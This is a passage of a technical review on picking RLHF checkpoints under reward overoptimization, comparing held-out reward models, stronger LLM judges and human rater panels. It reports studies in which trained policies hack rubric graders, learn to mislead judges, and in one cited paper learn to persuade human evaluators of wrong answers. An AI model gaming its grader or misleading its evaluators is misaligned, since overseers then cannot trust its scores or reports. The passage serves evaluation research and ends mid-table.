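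PaLM-L was also not an independent judge, because it had labelled the comparisons used to train the training reward models. According to the same researcher, the control model learned from that dataset too. It had a larger architecture and different pretraining, but no separate preference data. If PaLM-L's labels favoured something that people don't, all three scores could have risen together.

### The missing test

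No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have selected checkpoints with one learned reward model and then measured the regret under another, or under human ratings. Developers use second reward models as a check, as Meta did for Llama 2, but recent papers that describe their selection rule in detail mostly score held-out prompts with the same reward they used in training.

*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) selects checkpoints in a typical way. Every 25 steps, it samples 32 responses from the checkpoint for each of 128 fixed validation prompts, scores them with the reward model, and averages the ten best scores for each prompt. The policy was not trained on these prompts, but it was apparently trained against the same reward model. That is reasonable for a paper about how well different methods maximise a given reward, but it would not detect overoptimization.

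*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also selects checkpoints by average reward on validation prompts, using the public reward model ArmoRM for its chat experiments. For the final choice, it treats checkpoints whose reward is statistically close to the best as near-ties and uses a length-corrected reward as well, which protects against length bias but not against other errors in the reward model.

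Other recent methods do not use a second scorer. Nguyen and colleagues rank checkpoints by the training reward on the samples where the policy is most uncertain, and report that this matches or beats validation-based selection. However, their rewards check for correct answers. With a learned reward, the method would inherit the reward's errors. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of gold-scored samples to tune how a system combines its models when it generates responses. This resembles checkpoint selection, but there are no checkpoints from a training run to choose from.

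The missing experiment would modestly extend the synthetic setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. An online commenter once proposed a version of this experiment. A gold reward model labels a fixed number of comparisons. The researcher trains one reward model on part of them and a second on the rest, runs reinforcement learning against the first, and picks a checkpoint with the second. Scoring the checkpoints with the gold model then gives the regret of that choice and of simpler rules, such as taking the last checkpoint or stopping at a fixed KL distance.

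The comparison should also include runs that use *all* the preference data to train the training reward model. Holding out data for a second model makes the run worse, and without these baseline runs the experiment would credit the held-out model for finding the run's peak but ignore that loss. Each run yields only one regret figure, so the experiment would need many seeds. It would also need a gold model from a different family than the other two, or the correlated failures that Bai and colleagues worried about would make the held-out model look better than it is.

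Some indirect evidence suggests that the held-out model might do fairly well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same synthetic data with different random seeds, then optimised for the lowest of the five scores. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, this eliminated overoptimisation. This method could work only if, when one model overrated a response, at least one of the others usually did not.

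Checkpoint selection is easier in one respect than training against the lowest score from five reward models, because the policy is never trained on the held-out model's scores, which would push it to exploit that model's weaknesses. But selection relies on only one additional model's score. With PPO, even taking the lowest of five scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a small KL penalty, so under heavier optimization the policy produced responses that all five models overrated.

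### What the held-out data costs

Each comparison that goes to the held-out model is one fewer for the training reward. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data that gives an idea of the price, with P the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Halving the data costs between half a percentage point and one point of accuracy, depending on whether the logarithm is base 10 or natural. In either case a reward model 4.4 times as large would make up for it. (The formula is rough, and Bai and colleagues saw no such simple pattern when they trained on summarisation data.)

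Accuracy is only a proxy for how good a policy the reward can train. The earlier result of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias is more relevant because it concerns the peak gold gain. If that gain is proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then halving 46,000 comparisons to 23,000 reduces it by about 3%. On the running example's curve, a checkpoint about a quarter beyond the peak distance loses the same amount. So with a dataset of that size, the split is worthwhile if it keeps the developer from missing the peak by more than about a quarter. That condition seems easy to meet for a run without any other check.

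Small datasets are hard to split between two reward models. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer who split 3,000 comparisons evenly would have two reward models that are barely better than chance. An uneven split doesn't help either, because giving the training reward model more data leaves too little to train a useful evaluator.

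One alternative is to train both models on all the data. Coste and colleagues did this with their five reward models because training on less data gave higher validation loss and worse results. But both models may then learn the same mistakes in the labels. Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels to see how much of this noise a reward model would memorise. Their models agreed with about 77% of the labels on ordinary validation data, so a model that had memorised nothing should have agreed with about 23% of the swapped labels. Their models agreed with a little under half. Ramé and colleagues argue that different runs memorise noise in different ways, which would make a second seed more useful than it might seem, but training the two models on separate data avoids the problem altogether.

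A public reward model trained on someone else's comparisons requires no preference data from the developer. However, its scores may not match the preferences of the developer's own raters. The developer should also check whether it was trained on the same public datasets as the reward model used in training.

Held-out comparisons can also be used without training a scorer. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reserves 25% of each data source and checks, for each reserved pair, whether training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It selects the checkpoint with the highest share of such pairs. This takes little compute and works with a few hundred comparisons. But it tests the policy only on existing responses, and a policy can rank those correctly while its own responses get worse in ways that no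 reserved pair contains. This is the most important failure to detect in a run that optimises against a learned reward.

### Accuracy among good responses

A held-out reward model has to tell good checkpoints from slightly better ones, which is what reward models do worst. When Bai and colleagues kept only the test pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

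Part of that decline is unavoidable. Two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores, and under the Bradley–Terry model even a perfect scorer agrees with a rater only 62% of the time when the gap is half a point. This error averages out over many prompts. But Bai and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training data in that range. In one test pair, a person had written two replies to a question about American elections, one admitting to not knowing the answer and the other claiming to have searched the web and giving a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second reply much higher. If a policy gradually learns to bluff in this way, a held-out model that makes the same mistake will give higher scores to the later checkpoints.

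More data of the same kind may not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Training fits it as well as possible to the responses it sees, which usually come from the starting model. That fit is generally not the best one for what the policy writes later, even with unlimited data. A held-out model trained on the starting model's responses has the same problem.

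Ackermann and colleagues showed this drop in accuracy directly in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. They propose retraining the reward model with more weight on comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. With language models, one round of retraining raised the win rate on a summarisation task from 59.6% to 68.6% in a single-seed comparison. But leaving the reward model unchanged and measuring the KL penalty from the newer policy instead of the original one raised it to 67.5%. They had also flattened the weights until they were nearly equal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much accuracy a held-out model loses over a real run, or how much reweighting would recover.

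Collecting new comparisons is the more dependable fix. Bai and colleagues collected them on their trained policies' responses, which filled in the upper range of quality. For checkpoint selection, this suggests training the held-out model on responses from later policies, perhaps from a previous round or an earlier run, and keeping the starting model's responses for the training reward model. The two reward models would then be trained on different kinds of text as well as different comparisons, and the held-out model's data would be most relevant to the checkpoints that are hardest to separate.

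## How well does a stronger LLM judge find the best checkpoint?

A stronger LLM judge's scores can often show that a run has gone on too long. In several training runs published in 2026, the stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell while the training grader's scores kept rising. It is less certain whether human ratings would peak at the same checkpoint, because the researchers used the stronger judge as the gold standard and did not ask people to rate the same checkpoints.

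A judge's scores also depend on how the developer asks for them.

### Grading formats

In *pointwise* grading, the judge sees one response and gives it a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9. Such a coarse scale produces many ties, so for policy training they average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4. Grading ten checkpoints takes ten judgements per prompt.

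In *pairwise* grading, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or scores them side by side. Comparing ten checkpoints with each other takes 45 pairings, but comparing each with a single reference takes ten. A checkpoint from the middle of the run is probably a better reference than the starting model, which most later checkpoints may beat almost every time.

In *rubric* grading, the judge marks each criterion on a list as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a score between 0 and 1:

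score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

All weights count as positive here. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for naming a warning sign and 2 for not recommending a dangerous dose. A response that gives the right diagnosis and doesn't recommend a dangerous dose, but names no warning sign, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The judge in this study marks a whole rubric in one call, explains each mark, and has instructions to reject a multi-part criterion if any part is missing.

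### Correcting for order and length

Judges that see two responses at once tend to favour one position. Mahmoud and colleagues give the judge each pair in both orders and average the scores. If two responses differ by D without position bias, and being first adds δ to a response's score, the measured difference is D + δ in one order and D − δ in the other, so the average is D. When the judge only names a winner, a verdict that flips with the order can count as a tie. Pointwise grading, where each response is scored in its own prompt, avoids the problem, which is why *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, uses it.

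Order bias does little harm to checkpoint selection if it affects every checkpoint alike. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a judge score responses from trained image-and-text models against responses from their starting model. The judge's template always puts the starting model's response first and labels which response is which. Both choices could shift the scores, but probably by a similar amount for each checkpoint.

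Length is harder to deal with. Judges tend to favour long responses, and the usual correction is a regression with length as one of the explanatory variables. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of how language models build arguments, includes the number of characters in all its models of the judge's scores. For a comparison between checkpoints A and B, the same idea gives

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ + γ × (length of B's response − length of A's response)

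where p is the probability that the judge picks B. The corrected win rate is the value of p when the lengths are equal, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The regression needs pairs in which A's response is longer and pairs in which B's is, but a single training run may supply very few of one kind. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues examined most closely, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so hardly any prompt would have an early and a late response of similar length. The corrected win rate is then mostly an extrapolation. The correction can also remove real improvements, since an answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the earlier one left out. It's safer to plot both the raw and corrected win rates, and to worry if they peak at very different checkpoints.

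### A panel against two training graders

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. In each field, they did one training run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They compared both graders with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

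Every 25 steps, the training grader and the panel scored the current checkpoint's responses to the same 300 test prompts in each field. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. In all four runs, the training grader gave its highest score to the last checkpoint or one within 25 steps of it. That was nearly the right choice in the GPT-OSS-120B runs, where the panel's score also peaked near the end, but in the GPT-4o-mini runs the panel's score peaked around the middle.

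To find out what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues examined *new credits*, the criteria that the training grader marks as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They call a new credit incorrect if all three panel models reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rubric-weighted share of incorrect new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against GPT-4o-mini showed about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

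They also sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In 36%, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact point. These proportions barely changed during training. The policies apparently learned to trigger the graders' existing errors more often, so a developer might find a grader's weak points before training by comparing it with a stronger judge on the starting model's responses.

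As an external check, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to score the medical checkpoints on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Step | Panel score (%), GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench (%), GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench (%), GPT-OSS-120B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
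| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

In the GPT-4o-mini run, the HealthBench score peaks at step 200 and then declines. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the run loses 25% of its gain by step 450, but the loss is 19% when calculated from the scores they list.

These figures give a rough estimate of selection regret. Choosing by the training grader leads to roughly step 450, which loses 15% of the gain on the panel's scale and 19% on HealthBench's. Choosing by HealthBench loses 11% on the panel's scale. Choosing by the panel loses 2% or 10% on HealthBench's, depending on which of two nearly tied checkpoints (steps 250 and 350) ranks first. The stronger judges therefore help only modestly in this run. The policy kept most of what it had learned earlier, even though most late credits were incorrect. In the GPT-OSS-120B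 run, the last checkpoint loses only 3% of the HealthBench gain, so a better training grader removed most of the need for selection.

Mahmoud and colleagues report similar regret when they include the larger policies. Choosing with the training grader loses between 0.45% and 1.81% of panel reward (apparently percentage points). They had only one training seed per setting, so these figures don't show how much regret varies from run to run.

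### A steeper fall on science questions

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making rubric rewards harder to exploit. In their baseline runs, which are the relevant ones here, they trained Qwen3 models on medical or science rubrics without this method, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to held-out benchmark prompts.

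On a hard subset of HealthBench, the Sonnet score of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The GPT-4o-mini score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points, to about 46%, by step 600. Smaller policies declined too:

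| Policy size | Medicine: peak (%) | Medicine: mean, steps 400–600 (%) | Science: peak (%) | Science: mean, steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Almost all the disagreement between the judges was over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected. At step 600 on the science questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria and Sonnet accepted 46.0%. Sonnet accepted only 0.1% that GPT-4o-mini had rejected.

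For a developer, the science runs matter more than the medical ones because trusting the training grader would have done much more damage in them. They also show that the damage can differ greatly between two runs with the same grader and policy. However, the two papers are not independent replications, because they both come from Scale AI, share an author, use GPT-4o-mini as a training grader and take their training rubrics from the same collection.

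Yao and colleagues also saw a judge's score fall when they trained a 2-billion-parameter policy to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that checked little more than whether it refused. The reward rose, but a 235-billion-parameter judge scored the trained policy almost one point lower than its starting model on a ten-point scale. When the reward also compared responses with a reference answer, the same judge scored the trained policy slightly higher than the starting model, so the judge did not simply give all trained policies lower scores.

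### Can the judge's own bias explain the fall?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain why one judge's curve falls while the other's rises. A judge that is always five points too harsh would only lower its whole curve by five points.

In the earlier notation, each judge's score is gold quality, G(t), plus the judge's bias, b(t), and noise. Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels G(t) and leaves the difference between their biases. If the gap between the curves grows, at least one bias must have changed, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

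A judge's bias can also change as the policy changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose two judges both add 1 point per unit of completeness but penalise padding differently, and that over 200 steps the policy gains one unit of completeness and two units of padding. A judge that subtracts 0.2 per unit of padding raises its score by 0.6, while one that subtracts 0.7 lowers its score by 0.4. To know which judge is right, we would need to know how much people mind the padding.

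Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They say their comparison holds if the judge's bias is constant, but not if it depends on the policy's responses. They also offer other evidence that the policy got worse. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which few readers would prefer, and every late science response hit the length limit. For the last science checkpoint to be as good as the best one, Sonnet would have had to become about 21 points harsher towards the policy during training, which seems very unlikely. For medicine, a shift of about three points would be enough, which is plausible, so the medical runs are weaker evidence of a real decline.

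Judges' errors vary during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged responses from 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think to the same 76 prompts. They judged the responses for signs of behaviour such as deception or avoiding shutdown, not for general quality. The two judges agreed on 75% of responses after supervised fine-tuning, 55% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 88% at the end.

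Part of that swing in agreement comes from chance, because two judges who rarely flag anything will often agree. GPT-4o flagged 46% of responses at step 200 but only 12% at the end. If Gemini flagged the same shares as GPT-4o, Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.10 at step 200 and 0.43 at the end. So the judges' reliability still seems to have changed a good deal. They agreed least at the checkpoint where GPT-4o's curve peaked, which is a reason not to read much into the exact position of a peak.

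A stronger judge's score can also keep rising when the policy isn't improving. Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its labels. When policies were trained against small judges that scored immediately, the training reward rose while the gold judge's score fell, which is the usual pattern. Policies trained against small judges that reasoned first kept scoring well with the gold judge, but some did so by misleading it, and these also scored well with GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The two kinds of small judge had agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed test set.

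Training rewards whatever the grader overrates, and a stronger judge may overrate some of the same things. Its errors are therefore more likely to raise the scores of late checkpoints than to lower them, so when it picks the wrong checkpoint, it will probably pick one that is too late. A fall in the judge's score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a continued rise is weaker evidence that training is still going well.

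### What human labels add

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. They report macro-F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100 that weights the "met" and "unmet" labels equally.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
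| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel members agree with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar rubrics, so it is reasonable to treat them as competent graders. But the expert labels don't show that they are better than GPT-OSS-120B. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, much more closely than any of them matched the experts, so some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes.

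GPT-4o-mini is only about three to seven points behind the panel members on this test. That gap was little indication of how badly its scores would diverge from the panel's once a policy had trained against it. The experts had marked responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than from the trained policies. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the test is therefore evidence of the panel's general competence, not of its accuracy on their checkpoints.

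Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each response met them. The physicians' involvement makes the criteria more likely to matter to doctors, but it can't correct GPT-4.1's marking. Nor can it make a rubric complete. When the panel models judged without a rubric, they mostly preferred the starting model to the final checkpoint of the medical GPT-OSS-120B run. Yang and colleagues collected no human ratings. Yao and colleagues say they used a model because they had hundreds of checkpoints to evaluate, and describe it as a proxy for human judgement.

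A judge can also be exploited even if it agrees with people on ordinary text nearly as well as they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares judges with human annotators on 1,994 items. GPT-OSS-120B reached a κ of 0.756, against 0.801 between people, yet the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to mislead this same model.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) connected LLM judges more directly to human ratings of overoptimization in an older project, *AlpacaFarm*. They built a simulator in which language models replaced the human raters for both training and evaluation. They ranked eleven methods in the simulator, and again with human feedback used for training and evaluation. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The simulator also reproduced the overoptimization they saw with human feedback.

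In *AlpacaFarm*, training on simulated preferences reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback only after Dubois and colleagues made the simulated raters less consistent. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66%), but could give misleading results about overoptimization. They replaced it with 13 simulated raters, using different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the preferences used for training. For evaluation they kept the 13 raters but left out the random flips, since uniform noise doesn't change which model ranks higher. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that simulated raters can reproduce the general shape of the overoptimization curve, but its 0.98 correlation with human results is for methods of varied quality and doesn't measure how accurately a judge ranks neighbouring checkpoints.

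### Close pairs and ties

LLM judges have done less well in recent tests on closer comparisons, although none of these tests used checkpoints from an RLHF run. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared answers from two versions of an assistant and called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. On the other 57, they agreed with the LLM judge 72% of the time (95% interval 59% to 82%). *STATe-of-Thoughts* also found 72% agreement between its judge and the majority of human raters, on 50 pairs of arguments.

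Agreement figures depend heavily on how a study treats ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support systems, cites earlier measurements in which people agreed with each other on about 63% of comparisons when ties counted as a separate label, and on 81% without ties. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight judges matched the human label (A, B or tie) only about half the time, and adding judges didn't necessarily add independent information.

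*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) includes the closest comparison to one between two checkpoints of the same run. LLM judges agreed with one another least when comparing two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. This suggests that such pairs are hard to judge, although the study measured agreement between judges here, not agreement with people.

The way a judge handles ties can decide which checkpoint wins. Suppose people see no difference between an early and a late checkpoint on 41% of prompts, as in the assistant study, and prefer the early one on 60% of the rest. Suppose also that the judge agrees with people on 72% of those remaining prompts, whichever checkpoint they prefer. If the judge splits the ties evenly, the late checkpoint's win rate is 47%, so the early one correctly wins. If the judge must always pick a winner and gives 60% of the ties to the late checkpoint, perhaps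 because its answers are longer, the late checkpoint wins with 51.5%. The developer should therefore let the judge declare a tie and count it as half a win for each checkpoint.

### Validating the judge

A developer can check a judge against human labels before relying on it, but a small check can give false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the judge gave exactly the same rating as senior engineers on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched the reference ratings on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

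Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would give a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 93%. If those 12 matches held up in the full test, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 ratings, or 41%. Overfitting to the small subset probably explains much of the drop. But people rated only the 15 directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings supplied the other 39, so the full-test figure mostly measures agreement with that model.

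Wahi rewrote the judge's rubric over four rounds, with no lasting gain. Asking the judge to explain before scoring raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That difference is only five directories, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the change is easy to make.

The software around the judge needs checking too. In one of Wahi's experiments, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable ratings. The evaluation code silently filled in a 3 for every missing score. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. A similar fallback could distort checkpoint selection if very long or repetitive responses make the judge's output harder to parse, since late checkpoints would then receive the default score more often. A developer should count failed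 judgements separately for each checkpoint.

The most useful human labels for this purpose come from the run itself. The developer can have people compare responses from the judge's preferred checkpoint and an earlier rival on some of the same prompts, then subtract the human win rate from the judge's to estimate how much the judge overrates its choice. The developer should not use those prompts to tune the judge, or the estimate will be too optimistic in the same way as Wahi's 80%.

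## How reliable is a small panel of human raters?

A small human panel can recognise a checkpoint that has gone badly wrong, at least when raters can check the responses in the time they have. Panels are less reliable when two checkpoints are close in quality, because raters may disagree on about a third of the pairs. They can also favour the wrong checkpoint if training has made its mistakes more convincing. Most of the direct evidence is several years old, because researchers who study overoptimization now mostly use models instead of people.

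### Running a panel

The usual procedure is a blind comparison:

1. Sample prompts from the kind of use the developer has in mind, and have every checkpoint answer the same ones.
2. Show a rater the prompt and two responses in random order, without saying which checkpoint wrote which.
3. Ask which response is better, under written instructions, with "no difference" as a permitted answer.
4. Convert the choices into a win rate or an Elo rating for each checkpoint.

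The prompts used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't also be used for its final evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 Reddit posts to choose between models during development and left them out of their published evaluations. About two thirds of the posts in their dataset were about relationships, so their raters' judgments are most informative about that kind of text.

Removing the model's name isn't enough to blind raters. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals compare unlabelled work on *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI. They warn that graders may have recognised some models by their style. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Checkpoints from one run are harder to tell apart, but a rater may still infer that answers with many headings come from the same checkpoint,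 and start judging the checkpoint instead of the answer.

The instructions determine what the panel measures. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to style. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They also practised on shared examples, with feedback from the researchers. In an earlier project with less supervision, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

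Raters' standards can also drift over time. To detect this, the same team included a fixed comparison of the supervised model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches, and raters' preference stayed roughly constant. A developer who has early checkpoints rated one week and late ones the next needs a similar control, or can avoid the problem by mixing all the checkpoints into one batch.

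How ties are counted can change which checkpoint comes out ahead. Suppose raters compare checkpoints B and C with the same reference on 100 prompts each. B wins 30, loses 20 and ties 50, while C wins 52, loses 38 and ties 10. If ties are excluded, B leads by 60% to 58%. If each tie counts as half a win, C leads by 57% to 55%. In its 2022 crowdworker tests, Anthropic discarded comparisons when the worker was unsure. Counting ties as half a win is safer, as it is with LLM judges, because indifference suggests that the two responses are about equally good.

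Elo ratings put several checkpoints on one scale. If E is a checkpoint's rating, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model with scores multiplied by about 174, so a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the observed wins and losses most probable. They let a developer rank ten checkpoints without running all 45 pairings, but they assume that one scale can describe everyone's choices. If raters prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, no set of ratings can reproduce all three preferences. A direct win rate is enough to compare two finalists.

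### Human ratings of overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers' preference for the summaries fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

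That was an easy test for human raters. The posts were short, the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, and the most heavily optimised policies had moved very far from their starting point. The paper includes samples from one at a KL distance of 250 nats. The policies also came from separate runs against an early version of the reward model. The experiment shows that people notice severe overoptimisation, but not that they can pick the best of ten checkpoints from one run.

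Anthropic came closer to that in 2022, in the same project as the train and test reward models described earlier. At every turn of a conversation, two snapshots of the policy each offered a reply, and a crowdworker picked the one to continue from. The snapshots' Elo ratings improved significantly during training, but by less than the reward model predicted.

To find the cause, the researchers had the reward model score the same conversations that the crowdworkers had seen, which removed a significant part of the gap. During training, the policy had written a single reply to a conversation that other models had begun, but in the crowdworker test the snapshots had also written the earlier turns. Much of the apparent disagreement between people and the reward model therefore arose because they were judging different text. The rest may reflect real errors in the reward model, or the fact that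 preferences can't always be ranked on a single scale.

A developer who plots human and automatic scores side by side should use the same prompts and responses for both. Otherwise, a gap between the curves is not evidence that the automatic evaluator is wrong.

The project behind the simulated raters in the previous section also used 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. As policies trained on human feedback earned more reward, their human win rates rose and then fell.

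No later study appears to have had people rate a series of checkpoints from an RLHF run. Wolf and colleagues used a gold reward model instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares policies after 79 and 158 training steps. A panel could easily have compared them, but the paper uses GPT-4o as the judge because human evaluation is expensive and slow. The human evidence for the rise and fall therefore comes from models much weaker than today's.

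### How often do raters agree?

Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other on 72% of training comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% of a different subset. Agreement ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons to about 65% for the weakest labellers on pairs of summaries from a single trained policy. Researchers also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on those hard pairs. Responses from neighbouring checkpoints are probably about as similar as those summaries, so 65% is a more realistic expectation for checkpoint selection than 72%.

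Experts don't necessarily agree more often. Patwardhan and colleagues required the professionals in their project to have at least four years of experience. Two graders agreed on 71% of comparisons, even though each comparison took more than an hour on average.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met particular medical criteria. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but two physicians labelling at random would have agreed on about 65%, because 77% of all labels were "met". Cohen's κ is therefore a little under 0.4. The HealthBench developers reported agreement between physicians ranging from 55% to 75%.

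Human raters can agree very closely when the criteria are concrete. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, they agreed on 99.8% of pass/fail criteria. But in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own rubrics for the same questions, and their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%. High agreement may therefore mean only that the criteria left little to judge. It doesn't show that the criteria capture everything that makes a response good.

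Raters also seem to agree more about poor work than about good work. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers rated financial documents written by AI models. When one of them chose one of the better ratings, agreement was well below 50%. The physicians likewise disagreed most on borderline responses. A panel should therefore find it easier to reject a collapsed checkpoint than to choose between two good ones.

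A panel can be useful even if its raters often disagree. Suppose each rater picks the better response with probability p, and errors are independent and equally likely on every pair of responses. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72% agreement implies p ≈ 0.83. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time. In the summarisation project, using the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The model predicts about 78%, so most of the labellers' errors seem to have been independent.

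The physicians' disagreement was also mostly harmless. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in labels to some physicians being stricter than others, and 81.8% to the particular case rather than the physician or the criterion. Case-specific disagreement averages out over enough prompts, provided it doesn't favour one checkpoint.

### Wrong answers that persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make raters' errors favour one checkpoint. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers.

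In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, and reading it all would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. In the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

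| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before (%) | Wrong answers approved after (%) |
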